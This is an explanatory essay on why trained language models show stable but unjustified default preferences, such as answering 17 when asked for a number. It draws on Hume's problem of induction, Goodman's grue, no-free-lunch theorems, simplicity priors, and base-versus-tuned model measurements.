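# Unjustified but stable priors in trained AI models: how they are found and whether they can be justified

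## What an unjustified but stable prior is

In probability theory, a prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns to the possible answers to a question before considering the evidence. Trained AI models have something similar. When a request leaves a matter open, a model still favours some answers over others. It often favours the same ones each time, and often cannot give a reason that accounts for the preference. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people may hold beliefs without an argument for them. The same question arises for AI models, whose preferences researchers can measure directly.

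When a model is asked for a number between 1 and 30, every whole number in the range is a correct answer. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, measured how three Qwen3 models distributed probability across these numbers. An even split would give each number about 0.03. Two versions of Qwen3-4B assigned probabilities of 0.79 and 0.82 to 17. The larger Qwen3-8B assigned 0.53 to 15 and 0.47 to 17, leaving almost nothing for the other twenty-eight numbers.

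### How a language model produces an answer

A language model, in the strict sense, is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. A program around the model produces longer text by picking a token, appending it and feeding the result back in. Qwen3-4B therefore writes 17 in two steps, first a 1 and then a 7.

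Picking a token is called *sampling*, and a setting called temperature controls it. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, and as the temperature nears zero, it picks the most probable token almost every time.

The probabilities come from training, which has two phases. In *pretraining*, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal parameters, or weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in future. *Post-training* shapes how the model answers. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. In another form, instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests and suitable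 replies. The weights normally stay fixed after training. During a conversation, the model learns from the *context*, which is the text it is processing, and without added memory each new conversation begins from the same state.

### Prior, default and disposition

A *prior*, for a model as for a person, consists of the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers before it counts the evidence in front of it. Bayes' rule gives the prior its role. For two rival answers A and B and a piece of evidence E,

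$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

Suppose a model has to guess which number a stranger has written down. It starts out treating 17 as four times as probable as 15, then reads a clue that is twice as likely if the number is 15 as if it is 17. It should then still treat 17 as twice as probable as 15. A model that started with even odds should favour 15 after reading the same clue.

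Unlike that guessing game, "Give me a number" has no hidden number for the reply to match. Here 17 is a *default*, the answer or action a model favours when its instructions and context do not determine one. Defaults also occur in ordinary work, such as when a user asks for a program without naming a programming language, or when an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has two tools that would do the job equally well. The options in such cases usually differ a little in usefulness or familiarity, which makes it hard to isolate the source of a preference. Huang and Liu chose numbers to avoid this problem.

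A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not anybody puts it into words. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) expresses this as a conditional in which object O will enter state S, or is likely to, if condition C holds. Salt is soluble even while it is dry. Similarly, Qwen3-4B has a disposition to answer 17 when asked for a number, even while nobody is asking, and it need not contain a sentence like "17 is the best choice".

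The word "prior" also has two uses that are easy to confuse. It can mean a learning system's *inductive bias*, the tendency of its architecture and training procedure to favour one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. It can also mean the expectations that a trained model brings to every prompt. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, uses "model prior" in this second sense, for the probabilities a finished model gives at temperature 1 with no candidate tokens cut off. Ansari found one model line almost indifferent to 17 before instruction tuning and almost certain to answer 17 after it, though the architecture had not changed, so the two kinds of prior can differ. Training data and inductive bias both help form a finished model's expectations, which are then its starting point for the next prompt.

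### What "unjustified" means

A belief or preference is *unjustified* here if its holder can give no reason that both supports it and explains why the holder has it. For example, a model that writes Python whenever a request names no language may cite Python's good libraries as the reason. That is a good reason to choose Python, but it doesn't explain the habit if the model would write Python just as readily where libraries make no difference.

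Freedman and Toni (2026) looked for this kind of gap in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. Language models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each described by four attributes, and named the attribute that had mattered most. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted about 80% of new ones, so the choices were far from random. But the language model named the same attribute as the statistical model only about 61% of the time. The statistical model only reconstructs how the choices were made and could be wrong in particular cases, but a gap this large is enough to show that the reason a language model gives can differ from the one that drove its choice.

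An unjustified prior can still be correct. Someone who guesses the capital of Mongolia correctly has a true belief with nothing to support it, and a model that picks 17 when asked for a number between 1 and 30 has given a valid answer.

Nor does it mean unexplained. Huang and Liu increased a single internal activation in Qwen3-4B just before the model answered, and in the case they selected the reply changed from 17 to 15. The increase is a cause of the answer 15, known exactly, and nobody would offer it as a reason for preferring 15. (Where the original preference for 17 came from is a further question, which Huang and Liu leave open.)

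A prior can be unjustified without being *unjustifiable*. A child who washes her hands before meals because her parents do, and has never heard of germs, cannot justify the habit, but a doctor easily could. Similarly, there may be good reasons for a model's default that played no part in producing it, and someone who wants to keep the default can still give those reasons.

### Three senses of "stable"

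A default can be stable *across repeated samples*, meaning that the same prompt, run many times, mostly produces the same answer. When Ansari asked Qwen3-1.7B for a number up to 30 in its ordinary chat format, the model gave 12 a probability of 0.81, so about four in five replies would be 12. The sampling method can exaggerate this stability. In Huang and Liu's figures, Qwen3-8B divides its probability almost evenly between 15 and 17, but a program that always took the most probable token would return 15 every time.

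Stability *across rewordings* is rarer. Ansari also started Qwen3-1.7B's reply with "Answer:" and let the model complete it. The favourite changed from 12 to 15, now with a probability of 0.99, although the added word has no bearing on which number to choose. The model was very consistent within each format but inconsistent between them, so anyone who had tried only one format would have reported a firm favourite.

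The remaining sense is stability *under challenge*, when a user objects, argues or simply insists. The preprint *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* examines an extreme form of it, in which commitments resist almost any debunking because giving them up would change a person's whole picture of reality. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel found little firmness of any kind in the models of early 2025. ChatGPT 4.5 gave different preferences between waffles and eggs on different occasions, and would reverse itself. But he found the models very stable on widely shared knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. Stability in any of these senses does not establish truth, since a model can repeat a mistake in every wording and defend it against every objection.

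### The regress of reasons

Suppose someone asks why 17 is a good answer and is told that it looks random. If they ask why it looks random, the reply is that it is odd and is neither a round number nor an end of the range. If they ask why those features make a number look random, the reply is that people who wanted a random-looking number have tended to pick numbers with those features. They can then ask why past picks should be any guide to what will look random now.

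The chain of reasons can go three ways. There may always be a further reason, without end. The answer may be that past habits have been a good guide so far, which is circular because it relies on the past as a guide to show that the past is a guide. Or the reasons may simply stop here. Philosophers call this the *regress of reasons*, and often call the three outcomes Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient Greek sceptic. All three look unsatisfactory, because an endless chain never provides the support needed, a circular argument assumes what it is meant to show, and a stopping point is a belief without a reason.

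A person who picked 17 would also run out of answers after about as many questions, so it is no special defect in a model that some of its priors lack reasons. The question is whether a belief can ever properly end such a regress, and which beliefs can. One family of answers holds that inquiry always relies on some certainties that it does not test, which Wittgenstein compared to the hinges of a door. A model does face a difficulty that comes before the regress. It may have composed "It looks random" when asked, without that reason having played any part in its choice of 17. The chain of reasons would then have no connection to the choice.

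### Whether a model believes anything

It is disputed whether "belief" is the right word for a model's priors. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional view, someone believes there is beer in the fridge if their dispositions are close enough to the ones people associate with that belief, such as saying so when asked, going to the fridge when they want a beer, being surprised to find none, and concluding that there is something in the fridge. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. For example, a stingy host who denies having any beer still believes it is there. Someone with only half the dispositions is an in-between case, and on this view there need be no further fact about what they really believe.

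Some of these dispositions involve conscious experience, which nobody knows how to establish in a machine. Schwitzgebel therefore proposes a reduced notion, written "belief\*", which leaves experience out. A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if:

- it consistently gives this answer when asked directly;
- it frequently brings the fact in where the fact is relevant to something else;
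- it rarely denies it or professes ignorance of it;
- it commonly draws the obvious consequences where they matter;
- all of this stays relatively stable unless new evidence comes in.

In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The reply began with iron and ended with cobalt, the correct answer. He concluded that models of that time did not meet the conditions in general, but came close enough for common knowledge such as the capital of France. The conditions apply to any later model, although his conclusion about the models of that time is dated.

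Moore and Botterill (2023) reject the dispositional account of belief in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. Many philosophers think of a belief as a representation inside the mind that produces behaviour and is distinct from it. Schwitzgebel replies that people care what others believe because they want to know what others would do, feel and infer, and that a definition tied to the details of human brains would rule out machines before anyone had examined them.

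Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model, largely for practical reasons. An experimenter can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering a dollar if the event they pick happens, but a model cannot collect the dollar and may have no use for it. However, researchers can read and alter every internal state of a model, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask whether a model internally marks statements as true or false and uses those marks to determine what it writes. They set four conditions, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

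*Accuracy* requires that the marks be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. This is too weak by itself. One set of probes (small programs that read a model's internal activations) scored above 80% on common facts, but between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences with "not" in them. *Coherence* requires that the marks fit together, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same mark. *Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading the marks work across subjects, from cities to numbers. There is some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark, whose experiments Herrmann and Levinstein cite, found that even statements about cities could need a different reading when they were phrased negatively. *Use* requires that the marks affect the model's output. If researchers flip the mark on "umbrellas help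 keep people dry" and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the mark was guiding what it wrote.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones. A representation could therefore meet all four of their conditions and still be unjustified. Testing accuracy also requires a known correct answer, and there is none for a free choice of number or for whether humans have free will. Many of the priors people would most like to examine concern such open questions, so the accuracy test cannot be applied to them directly.

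Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make these systems seem more human than they are. Some readers took this as a claim that a mere predictor of tokens cannot have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replied that the point was about the use of words, not metaphysics. The word "belief" ordinarily applies to creatures that find things out by engaging with the world and then change what they do. A simple chatbot cannot check whether there is water in a pot by going to look. Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, the ability to run code or retrieve web pages, and eventually a body.

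In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers the term "quasi-beliefs", which lets him discuss models without deciding whether they have genuine minds. We can discuss priors and defaults without even that term. Qwen3-4B gives 17 a probability of 0.79, and we can ask what produced that figure and whether anything justifies it without first deciding whether the model believes anything about 17.

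## Why every learner must assume something its data cannot support

Nothing supports Qwen3-4B's preference for 17, which is not very surprising because a free choice of number has no correct answer. But expectations about the world can be right or wrong, and people usually think that experience supports them. Someone who has often eaten bread expects the next slice to be nourishing, and would give the earlier slices as the reason. The philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), that this reason is incomplete and that no argument can complete it.

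### Hume's argument

The inference goes from "all the bread I have observed was nourishing" to "the next slice will be nourishing". The earlier slices are evidence only about themselves, so something has to connect them to the next one. Hume thought the connection was a supposition that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which *The Problem of Induction* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Uniformity Principle. If someone could argue for this principle, they could add it as a premise and the inference would be sound.

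Hume recognised only two kinds of argument. A *demonstrative* argument uses reasoning alone, as in geometry, and nobody can deny its conclusion without contradiction. But we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. We can clearly imagine, for example, bread that looks like yesterday's but poisons us, so no demonstrative argument can establish the Uniformity Principle.

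A *probable* argument relies on experience. The obvious one, that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, is circular. It infers unobserved cases from observed ones, so it needs the Uniformity Principle as a premise. Since both kinds of argument fail, no chain of reasoning supports the inference from past bread to the next slice.

Claiming only that the next slice will *probably* be nourishing doesn't avoid the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) note in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that we can also suppose without contradiction that induction is not even likely to give correct conclusions. Some philosophers have tried the weaker claim anyway, since the mere possibility of poisonous bread doesn't show that it is likely. Bertrand Russell wrote that if nobody could answer Hume, there would be no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity.

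### What habit explains, and whether it justifies

Hume explained these inferences by custom, or habit. After seeing flame and heat together many times, a person who sees a flame expects heat without reasoning about it. He called the resulting belief "as unavoidable as to feel the passion of love, when we receive benefits". He also thought it fortunate that such beliefs come from habit, because reasoning is slow, often mistaken and absent in infants, who also need to form expectations.

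This explains why people have the expectation, but it is less clear that it justifies the expectation. Hume is traditionally read as a sceptic who held that an inference is unjustified unless a chain of reasoning supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reading requires an extra premise linking reasoning to justification, and that some scholars doubt Hume accepted it. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim about which mental process produces the inference, not about whether the inference is a good one.

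Cottrell (2024), in *Natural Teleology in Hume's "Sceptical Solution"*, argues that the purely psychological reading doesn't fit the text. Hume wrote that a chain of reasons must end in something present to memory or the senses, or else the belief is "entirely without foundation". A belief of that sort would still have a cause, such as wishful thinking, so by "foundation" Hume must have meant more than a cause. Cottrell takes him to have been asking what gives us a warrant for inductive inferences, and finds four possible answers in the *Enquiry*:

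- Custom is useful, because without it nobody could choose suitable means to an end.
- Custom is unavoidable, which might make its products legitimate or might only excuse us for having them.
- Custom is reliable, in that the beliefs it produces are mostly true.
- Custom has a natural function, which is to supply true beliefs about things we have not observed.

Cottrell thinks the last of these underlies the others. A heart's function is to circulate blood, and it works well when it does. Similarly, creatures need true beliefs about nearby objects to survive, and custom works well when it supplies them. An inductive inference then has warrant if it comes from custom working well, whether or not the creature knows anything about custom. This warrant covers the objects of ordinary life but not, for example, the first cause of the universe, which fits Hume's advice to confine inquiry to common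 life.

On Cottrell's reading, an expectation that its holder cannot justify may still be warranted, depending on where the habit behind it came from. Cottrell allows that a being exactly like a person, except that its faculties had no natural functions, might reason the same way without warrant. It is hard to say how this would apply to a language model, because training it to predict text and earn high ratings tends to favour truth to some extent but does not directly target it.

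### Grue, or more of the same in which respect

Expecting more of the same is useless until something settles what counts as the same. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with the invented word *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.

An object is "grue" if it is green and has been examined by now, or is blue and has not been. Every emerald examined so far was green, so every one was also grue. Extending the green pattern predicts that the next emerald will be green, while extending the grue pattern predicts that it will be blue. Both patterns have held without exception, so the emeralds seen so far are not enough to decide between the two predictions.

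Goodman argued that whether a colour word's definition mentions observation depends on the vocabulary we start with. He was answering the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions observation, whereas "green" simply names a colour. Let *bleen* mean blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue and already observed, or bleen and not yet observed, so for them "green" is the word whose definition mentions observation.

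Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the example as a problem about describing induction, separate from the problem of justifying it. Even if we knew that extending past patterns is legitimate, we would still not know which pattern to extend. Goodman tried to say which words are suitable for induction, and settled on a restricted set of "projectable" ones. Others concluded that the Uniformity Principle has no content, since nature is always uniform in some respects and not in others.

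### No free lunch

In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved similar results, which became known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*, about algorithms that learn from labelled examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is either hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or fresh, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not. A learner tries some kinds and has to work out from them whether the others are tasty.

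Suppose the learner has tried five kinds. Two hot ones (bright and fresh, dull and reeking) were tasty. Three cold ones (bright and fresh, bright and reeking, dull and fresh) were not. Each of the three untried kinds may be tasty or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the list, all consistent with what the learner has seen.

One obvious rule is that hot bowls are tasty and cold ones are not. A perverse rule gives the same answers as this one for the five kinds already tried and the opposite answers for the other three, much as "grue" and "green" both fit the emeralds already seen. The table shows how many untried bowls each rule gets right under each completion (T for tasty, N for not tasty).

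| Hot, bright, reeking | Hot, dull, fresh | Cold, dull, reeking | Obvious rule | Perverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | 2 | 1 |
| T | T | N | 3 | 0 |
| T | N | T | 1 | 2 |
| T | N | N | 2 | 1 |
| N | T | T | 1 | 2 |
| N | T | N | 2 | 1 |
| N | N | T | 0 | 3 |
| N | N | N | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | | | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Any other rule would also average 1.5 out of 3. Each untried bowl is tasty in four of the completions and not tasty in the other four, so any guess about it is right in exactly half of them. The general theorem extends this to any finite number of cases. If *U* gives equal weight to every possible labelling *f*, then for any learning algorithm *A* and any incomplete set of examples,

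$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim U}\left[\text{error rate of } A \text{ on unseen cases}\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He concluded the same even of cross-validation, a standard method which picks the algorithm that does best on data held back from training, and "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst.

The weak point in this conclusion is that it averages over all 256 possible labellings of the eight bowls with equal weight. Equal weighting is a prior with strong consequences, even though it may look like having no opinion. After the learner has seen five labels, eight labellings remain possible, and each untried bowl has a probability of one half of being tasty. After seven labels, two labellings remain, and the probability for the last bowl is still one half. A learner with this prior can learn nothing about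 a new case from old ones. Some early critics therefore described the theorem as a result about a universe in which learning is impossible.

Wolpert replied that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that it suits the world's actual distribution of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think critics were wrong to accept this burden of proof, because weighting all problems equally is itself an assumption and Wolpert gave no adequate reason for it. They propose a weaker statement that doesn't need this assumption: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. This is because each such algorithm has an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others.

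The weaker statement resembles the part of Hume's argument about demonstration. We can always describe, without contradiction, a world where a given algorithm fails, so mathematics alone cannot guarantee that it will succeed. This does not rule out a guarantee from experience, which Hume addresses separately with his charge of circularity.

### Justification relative to a class of rules

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also ask how learning theory can prove some methods better than others if every algorithm needs a bias. They answer that many standard methods are not complete algorithms until the user supplies a set of candidate rules along with the data. Learning theorists call this set a *hypothesis class* or a *model*, which here does not mean a trained system such as Qwen3-4B. The user states the bias openly by choosing the class.

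In the oatmeal case, suppose the class contains only rules based on a single feature, plus the rules "every bowl is tasty" and "no bowl is tasty." Only "hot bowls are tasty" fits all five observations, so the learner can now predict the remaining three. The data have not changed; the choice of class ruled out the other seven completions.

A common method of this kind is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. Suppose that the examples, and the later cases on which we judge the rule, are independent draws from one fixed source. If the class contains |*F*| rules and there are *n* examples, then

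$$\text{expected error of the chosen rule} - \text{error of the best rule in the class} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, the standard method, which picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the examples, chooses a rule that is on average at most about 6 percentage points worse than the best one in the class. With a million rules, this gap is at most about 8 points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most mistakes, comes just as close to the worst rule in the class. So there is good reason to prefer the standard method whatever class we choose. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a *model-relative* justification.

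The guarantee does not show that the class contains a good rule. If the best rule in it is wrong 45% of the time, the method will find one about that bad. The guarantee also assumes that later cases come from the same source as earlier ones, which is a uniformity assumption of the kind Hume asked about. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept both points. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same point about simplicity, arguing that a method can be justified relative to a class but that no class has an absolute justification.

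The reply weakens the idea that all learning depends on one enormous assumption about nature. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume made a logical error. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. Scientists usually argue about local assumptions, such as whether a sample is representative, and can often find evidence for them. But that evidence relies on further assumptions, so the justification becomes a regress rather than a circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that asking what ultimately justifies a learning algorithm's predictions is the old problem of induction.

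### Preferring simple hypotheses

If every learner needs a bias, a preference for simplicity is an attractive one. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", and "hot bowls are tasty" seems simpler than its contrived rival. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a precise measure of simplicity based on the length of computer programs.

Imagine that every possible observation is a string of zeros and ones. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the prior for a string *b*, relative to a general-purpose computer *U*, as

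$$\lambda_U(b) = \sum_{\rho} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}.$$

The sum covers every program ρ that makes *U* output a string starting with *b*, except programs that only add extra bits to one already counted. ℓ(ρ) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program contributes about one in a million. A string therefore gets a high prior if a short program produces it, or if many programs do. λ is roughly the chance of getting *b* by feeding the computer random coin flips.

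After a long run of zeros, this prior seems to favour another zero. In Python, two short lines will print zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then only ones needs a counter and several more lines. But the comparison depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a single basic command and printing zeros forever takes a long program. With that language, the same formula favours a one after ten zeros. Neth concludes that the Solomonoff prior cannot by itself justify preferring green to grue, because the choice of language already determines which one it favours.

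Defenders of the prior reply that the choice of computer matters less as data accumulate. Any general-purpose computer can run a program that imitates another, so the shortest programs for a string on two computers differ in length by at most a fixed amount, and the predictions almost surely converge. But that amount can be arbitrarily large, and no particular quantity of data guarantees that the predictions agree. Also, no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. Computable approximations exist, but Neth argues that they do not always converge. If so, a defender must choose between convergence and a method that someone could use.

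Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, imagines a language in which only fairies have short descriptions. A scientist using it would start out nearly certain that fairies exist. Ideally, a learner's language would have words that match the real divisions in nature, but finding those divisions is one purpose of inquiry, so we cannot require a learner to have them at the start. Pruss proposes a language that suits human beings as communicators. He offers two reasons why such a language should lead to truth: human nature may require some trust in itself, and a good God who loves truth would make that trust well placed. Many readers will reject the theological reason, and without it the proposal rests on a trust in human nature that comes before the evidence.

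### The simplicity bias of neural networks

A large neural network can represent a very wide range of functions, including some that fit its training examples perfectly but are wrong about everything else. Such networks still often predict new cases well, so something besides the training examples and the limits on what the network can represent must narrow the choice of function.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for the bias in a setting small enough to measure it. They studied functions that take seven binary inputs and return a 0 or a 1. There are 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They gave an untrained ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. How often each function appeared is a direct estimate of the network's prior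 over functions.

The prior strongly favoured simple functions, with complexity measured by how far a compression method could shorten a function's list of 128 outputs. With each extra bit of complexity, a function's probability roughly halved, while the number of functions doubles. The two trends nearly cancel, so the network was about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one, even though complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones.

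To test whether this bias toward simplicity was responsible for good predictions, Mingard and colleagues weakened it, which in networks of this type can be done by starting from more widely spread random weights. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker bias did significantly worse when the function to be learned was simple, and both did poorly when it was very complex. They also tried a learner with no bias, which picked at random from the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training examples. Like a learner that gives all eight completions of the oatmeal list equal weight, it did no better than chance.

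The weakened network still strongly preferred simple functions, giving the simplest ones an estimated 10²⁵ times the probability of an average one. Even this was too little to offset the far greater number of complex functions, so the network needed a bias of about the right strength as well as the right direction. Tests on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), showed a similar pattern, although those systems were too large for the same calculation.

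This does not prove that simple functions are more likely to be true. Averaged over all possible functions, the three learners would do equally badly, by the no-free-lunch theorem. The bias toward simplicity helps because the data people care about tend to have simple structure. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks in science reflects something deep about nature. They may well be right, but they are inferring this from success so far, and Hume would have asked what justifies expecting that success to continue.

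Preferring simple solutions can also lead to errors in practice. Suppose a network is trained to recognise cows using photographs taken in fields. Detecting grass may be simpler than detecting cows and work equally well on those photographs, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes distrusting simple solutions to long-unsolved problems, because such solutions are likely to rely on superficial features of the training data.

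These experiments used small classifiers, not language models. Mingard and colleagues think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training procedure introduces. A general preference for simplicity also does not explain a particular default such as 17.

### Hume's conditions and language models

Hume's account of habit sounds much like a description of training, since in both, repeated exposure to a pattern produces an expectation. Wu (2026), in *Hume's Representational Conditions for Causal Judgment*, argues that the resemblance is only partial. According to Wu, Hume assumed three conditions that later mathematical accounts of learning left out, and language models update statistically without meeting any of them.

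*Experiential grounding* requires ideas to come from sensory experience. Hume thought a person born blind could have no idea of colour. *Structured retrieval* requires the mind to be able to call up an organised range of related cases. When someone claims that all triangles are equilateral, the word "triangle" should bring right-angled ones to mind as counterexamples. *Vivacity transfer* requires a present experience to pass some of its liveliness to the idea it calls up, so that a person who sees a flame feels convinced of its heat rather than merely thinking of it.

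Bayes' rule requires none of these. It can apply to hypotheses about things nobody has perceived, it does not depend on how anyone recalls them, and it yields a number rather than a feeling. Wu does not regard this as a fault in the rule, which concerns how beliefs should change rather than what they consist of.

Wu presents the conditions as requirements for causal *judgment*, such as the general claim that fire causes burning. Wu allows that a system that fails them might still make causal *inferences*, as a dog does when it hears a bell and expects food. But Wu derives the grounding and vivacity conditions from Hume's account of inference, and writes that someone who had never perceived fire could not make the inference from it at all. If that is right, a language model that failed these two conditions would lack even the dog's kind of expectation, which is a much stronger conclusion than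 the one Wu states.

The argument that models lack grounding is strongest for models trained only on text. Such a model gets its information about fire from people who have seen fire, but it has never seen fire itself. The argument is less clear for models that also learn from images. It is hard to say whether processing an image counts as having a sensory impression in Hume's sense, and Wu doesn't discuss this question.

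Wu's claim about structured retrieval is weaker. Wu says that a model's attention mechanism, which weights some parts of the context more heavily than others, is not the organised retrieval that Hume had in mind. Yet Wu also insists that the condition applies regardless of the retrieval mechanism, so the fair test is what a system can do. A current language model asked whether all triangles are equilateral will readily offer a right-angled one as a counterexample. It might still fail on less familiar concepts, but we would need evidence of that. Wu cites work suggesting that models follow surface patterns in text instead of causal structure, but all of it was published by 2024, before the current generation of models.

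Vivacity includes both a feeling of conviction and the effects of that conviction, and a test would need to separate them. Nobody can yet test for the feeling in a machine, but researchers can measure the effects, which according to Wu are guiding action and keeping competing ideas from taking over. For example, an expectation guides action if it changes which tool an agent uses, and it resists competing ideas if it survives a user's objections. Some but not all of a model's expectations may pass such tests.

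Wu calls the discussion of language models an illustration and does not claim to show that missing conditions cause any particular failure. As an illustration, it gives a reason to be cautious about applying Hume's words "belief" and "custom" to what a model does, but people's expectations are still no better supported than a model's. Someone who has felt the heat of many fires, can recall them at will and is convinced that the next one will burn still has neither of Hume's two kinds of argument that it will.

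## How training gives a model its defaults

A model's habit of answering 17, or of writing so many stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, comes from the text it learned from and from its post-training. A general bias toward simple functions does not explain such habits. Researchers can partly separate the effects of pretraining and post-training because several developers publish the *base* model, the version that exists after pretraining, alongside the finished one. The training data for OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, are also public.

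### Text frequencies

During pretraining, the penalty at each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a phrase continues with "seven" in 60 of 100 passages and with "three" in the other 40, the penalty is lowest when the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.6 and "three" a probability of 0.4, whether or not the writers had any reason for their choices.

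The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. In their results and three earlier studies combined, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7, where an even split would give 10%. Ansari found that 7 was also the most probable answer between 1 and 10 in 11 of 16 base models. The models may have learned this preference from human writing, though nobody has traced it to particular texts. Over larger ranges, some base models spread their answers almost evenly. The base version of OLMo-2-7B gave its most probable number between 1 and 30 a probability of only 0.045, compared with 0.033 for an even split.

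Finished models are usually much less varied than this, but learning from examples does not by itself cause the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the probability that two independent replies to the same prompt match. It proves that this probability differs between a model and the source it imitates by at most √KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's. A model that imitates its source closely enough must therefore be about as varied as the source. In the paper's experiments, four post-trained models were trained further on people's answers to three large surveys. At the start, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, and with enough examples all four came close to the human level. Retraining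 can therefore weaken a default, and a model that remains less varied than its source has either seen too few suitable examples or learned from something other than imitation.

### Number choice before and after tuning

Ansari compared the base and finished versions of seventeen model lines, none larger than 8 billion parameters. Ansari asked the finished models for a random integer within a range, and their replies began with "Answer:". A base model only continues text, so Ansari gave it two examples of such a question with its answer and let it complete a third. Ansari then calculated the probability of every number from the model itself instead of counting replies, which removed sampling error.

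Two pairs were excluded because the finished model almost never answered with only a number. In all 15 remaining pairs, the finished model spread its probability less evenly than the base model did. The table shows six of these pairs for the range 1 to 30. "Unevenness" is the total variation distance, the share of the probability that would have to move to make all thirty numbers equally likely. Its maximum for this range is 0.967.

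| Model line | Unevenness, base → finished | Favourite, base → finished | Probability of 17, base → finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 0.135 → 0.966 | 5 → 17 | 0.03 → 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 → 0.946 | 15 → 17 | 0.07 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 → 0.924 | 17 → 17 | 0.20 → 0.96 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 → 0.520 | 19 → 17 | 0.04 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 → 0.960 | 17 → 15 | 0.18 → 0.00 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 → 0.260 | 17 → 17 | 0.06 → 0.07 |

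Gemma-3-4b had the largest change and SmolLM2-1.7B the smallest. Eight of the 15 pairs are Qwen models, which probably share much of their training, so the 15 results are not fully independent. But the models from four other developers all changed in the same direction.

The finished models favoured different numbers. After tuning, the probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, and only three finished models kept their base version's favourite. Ansari concludes that tuning makes a model concentrate its answers on a favourite, but that the favourite differs between models and the base version does not predict it. The usual cutting off of improbable tokens during sampling explains very little of this concentration, typically adding only 0.035 to the unevenness.

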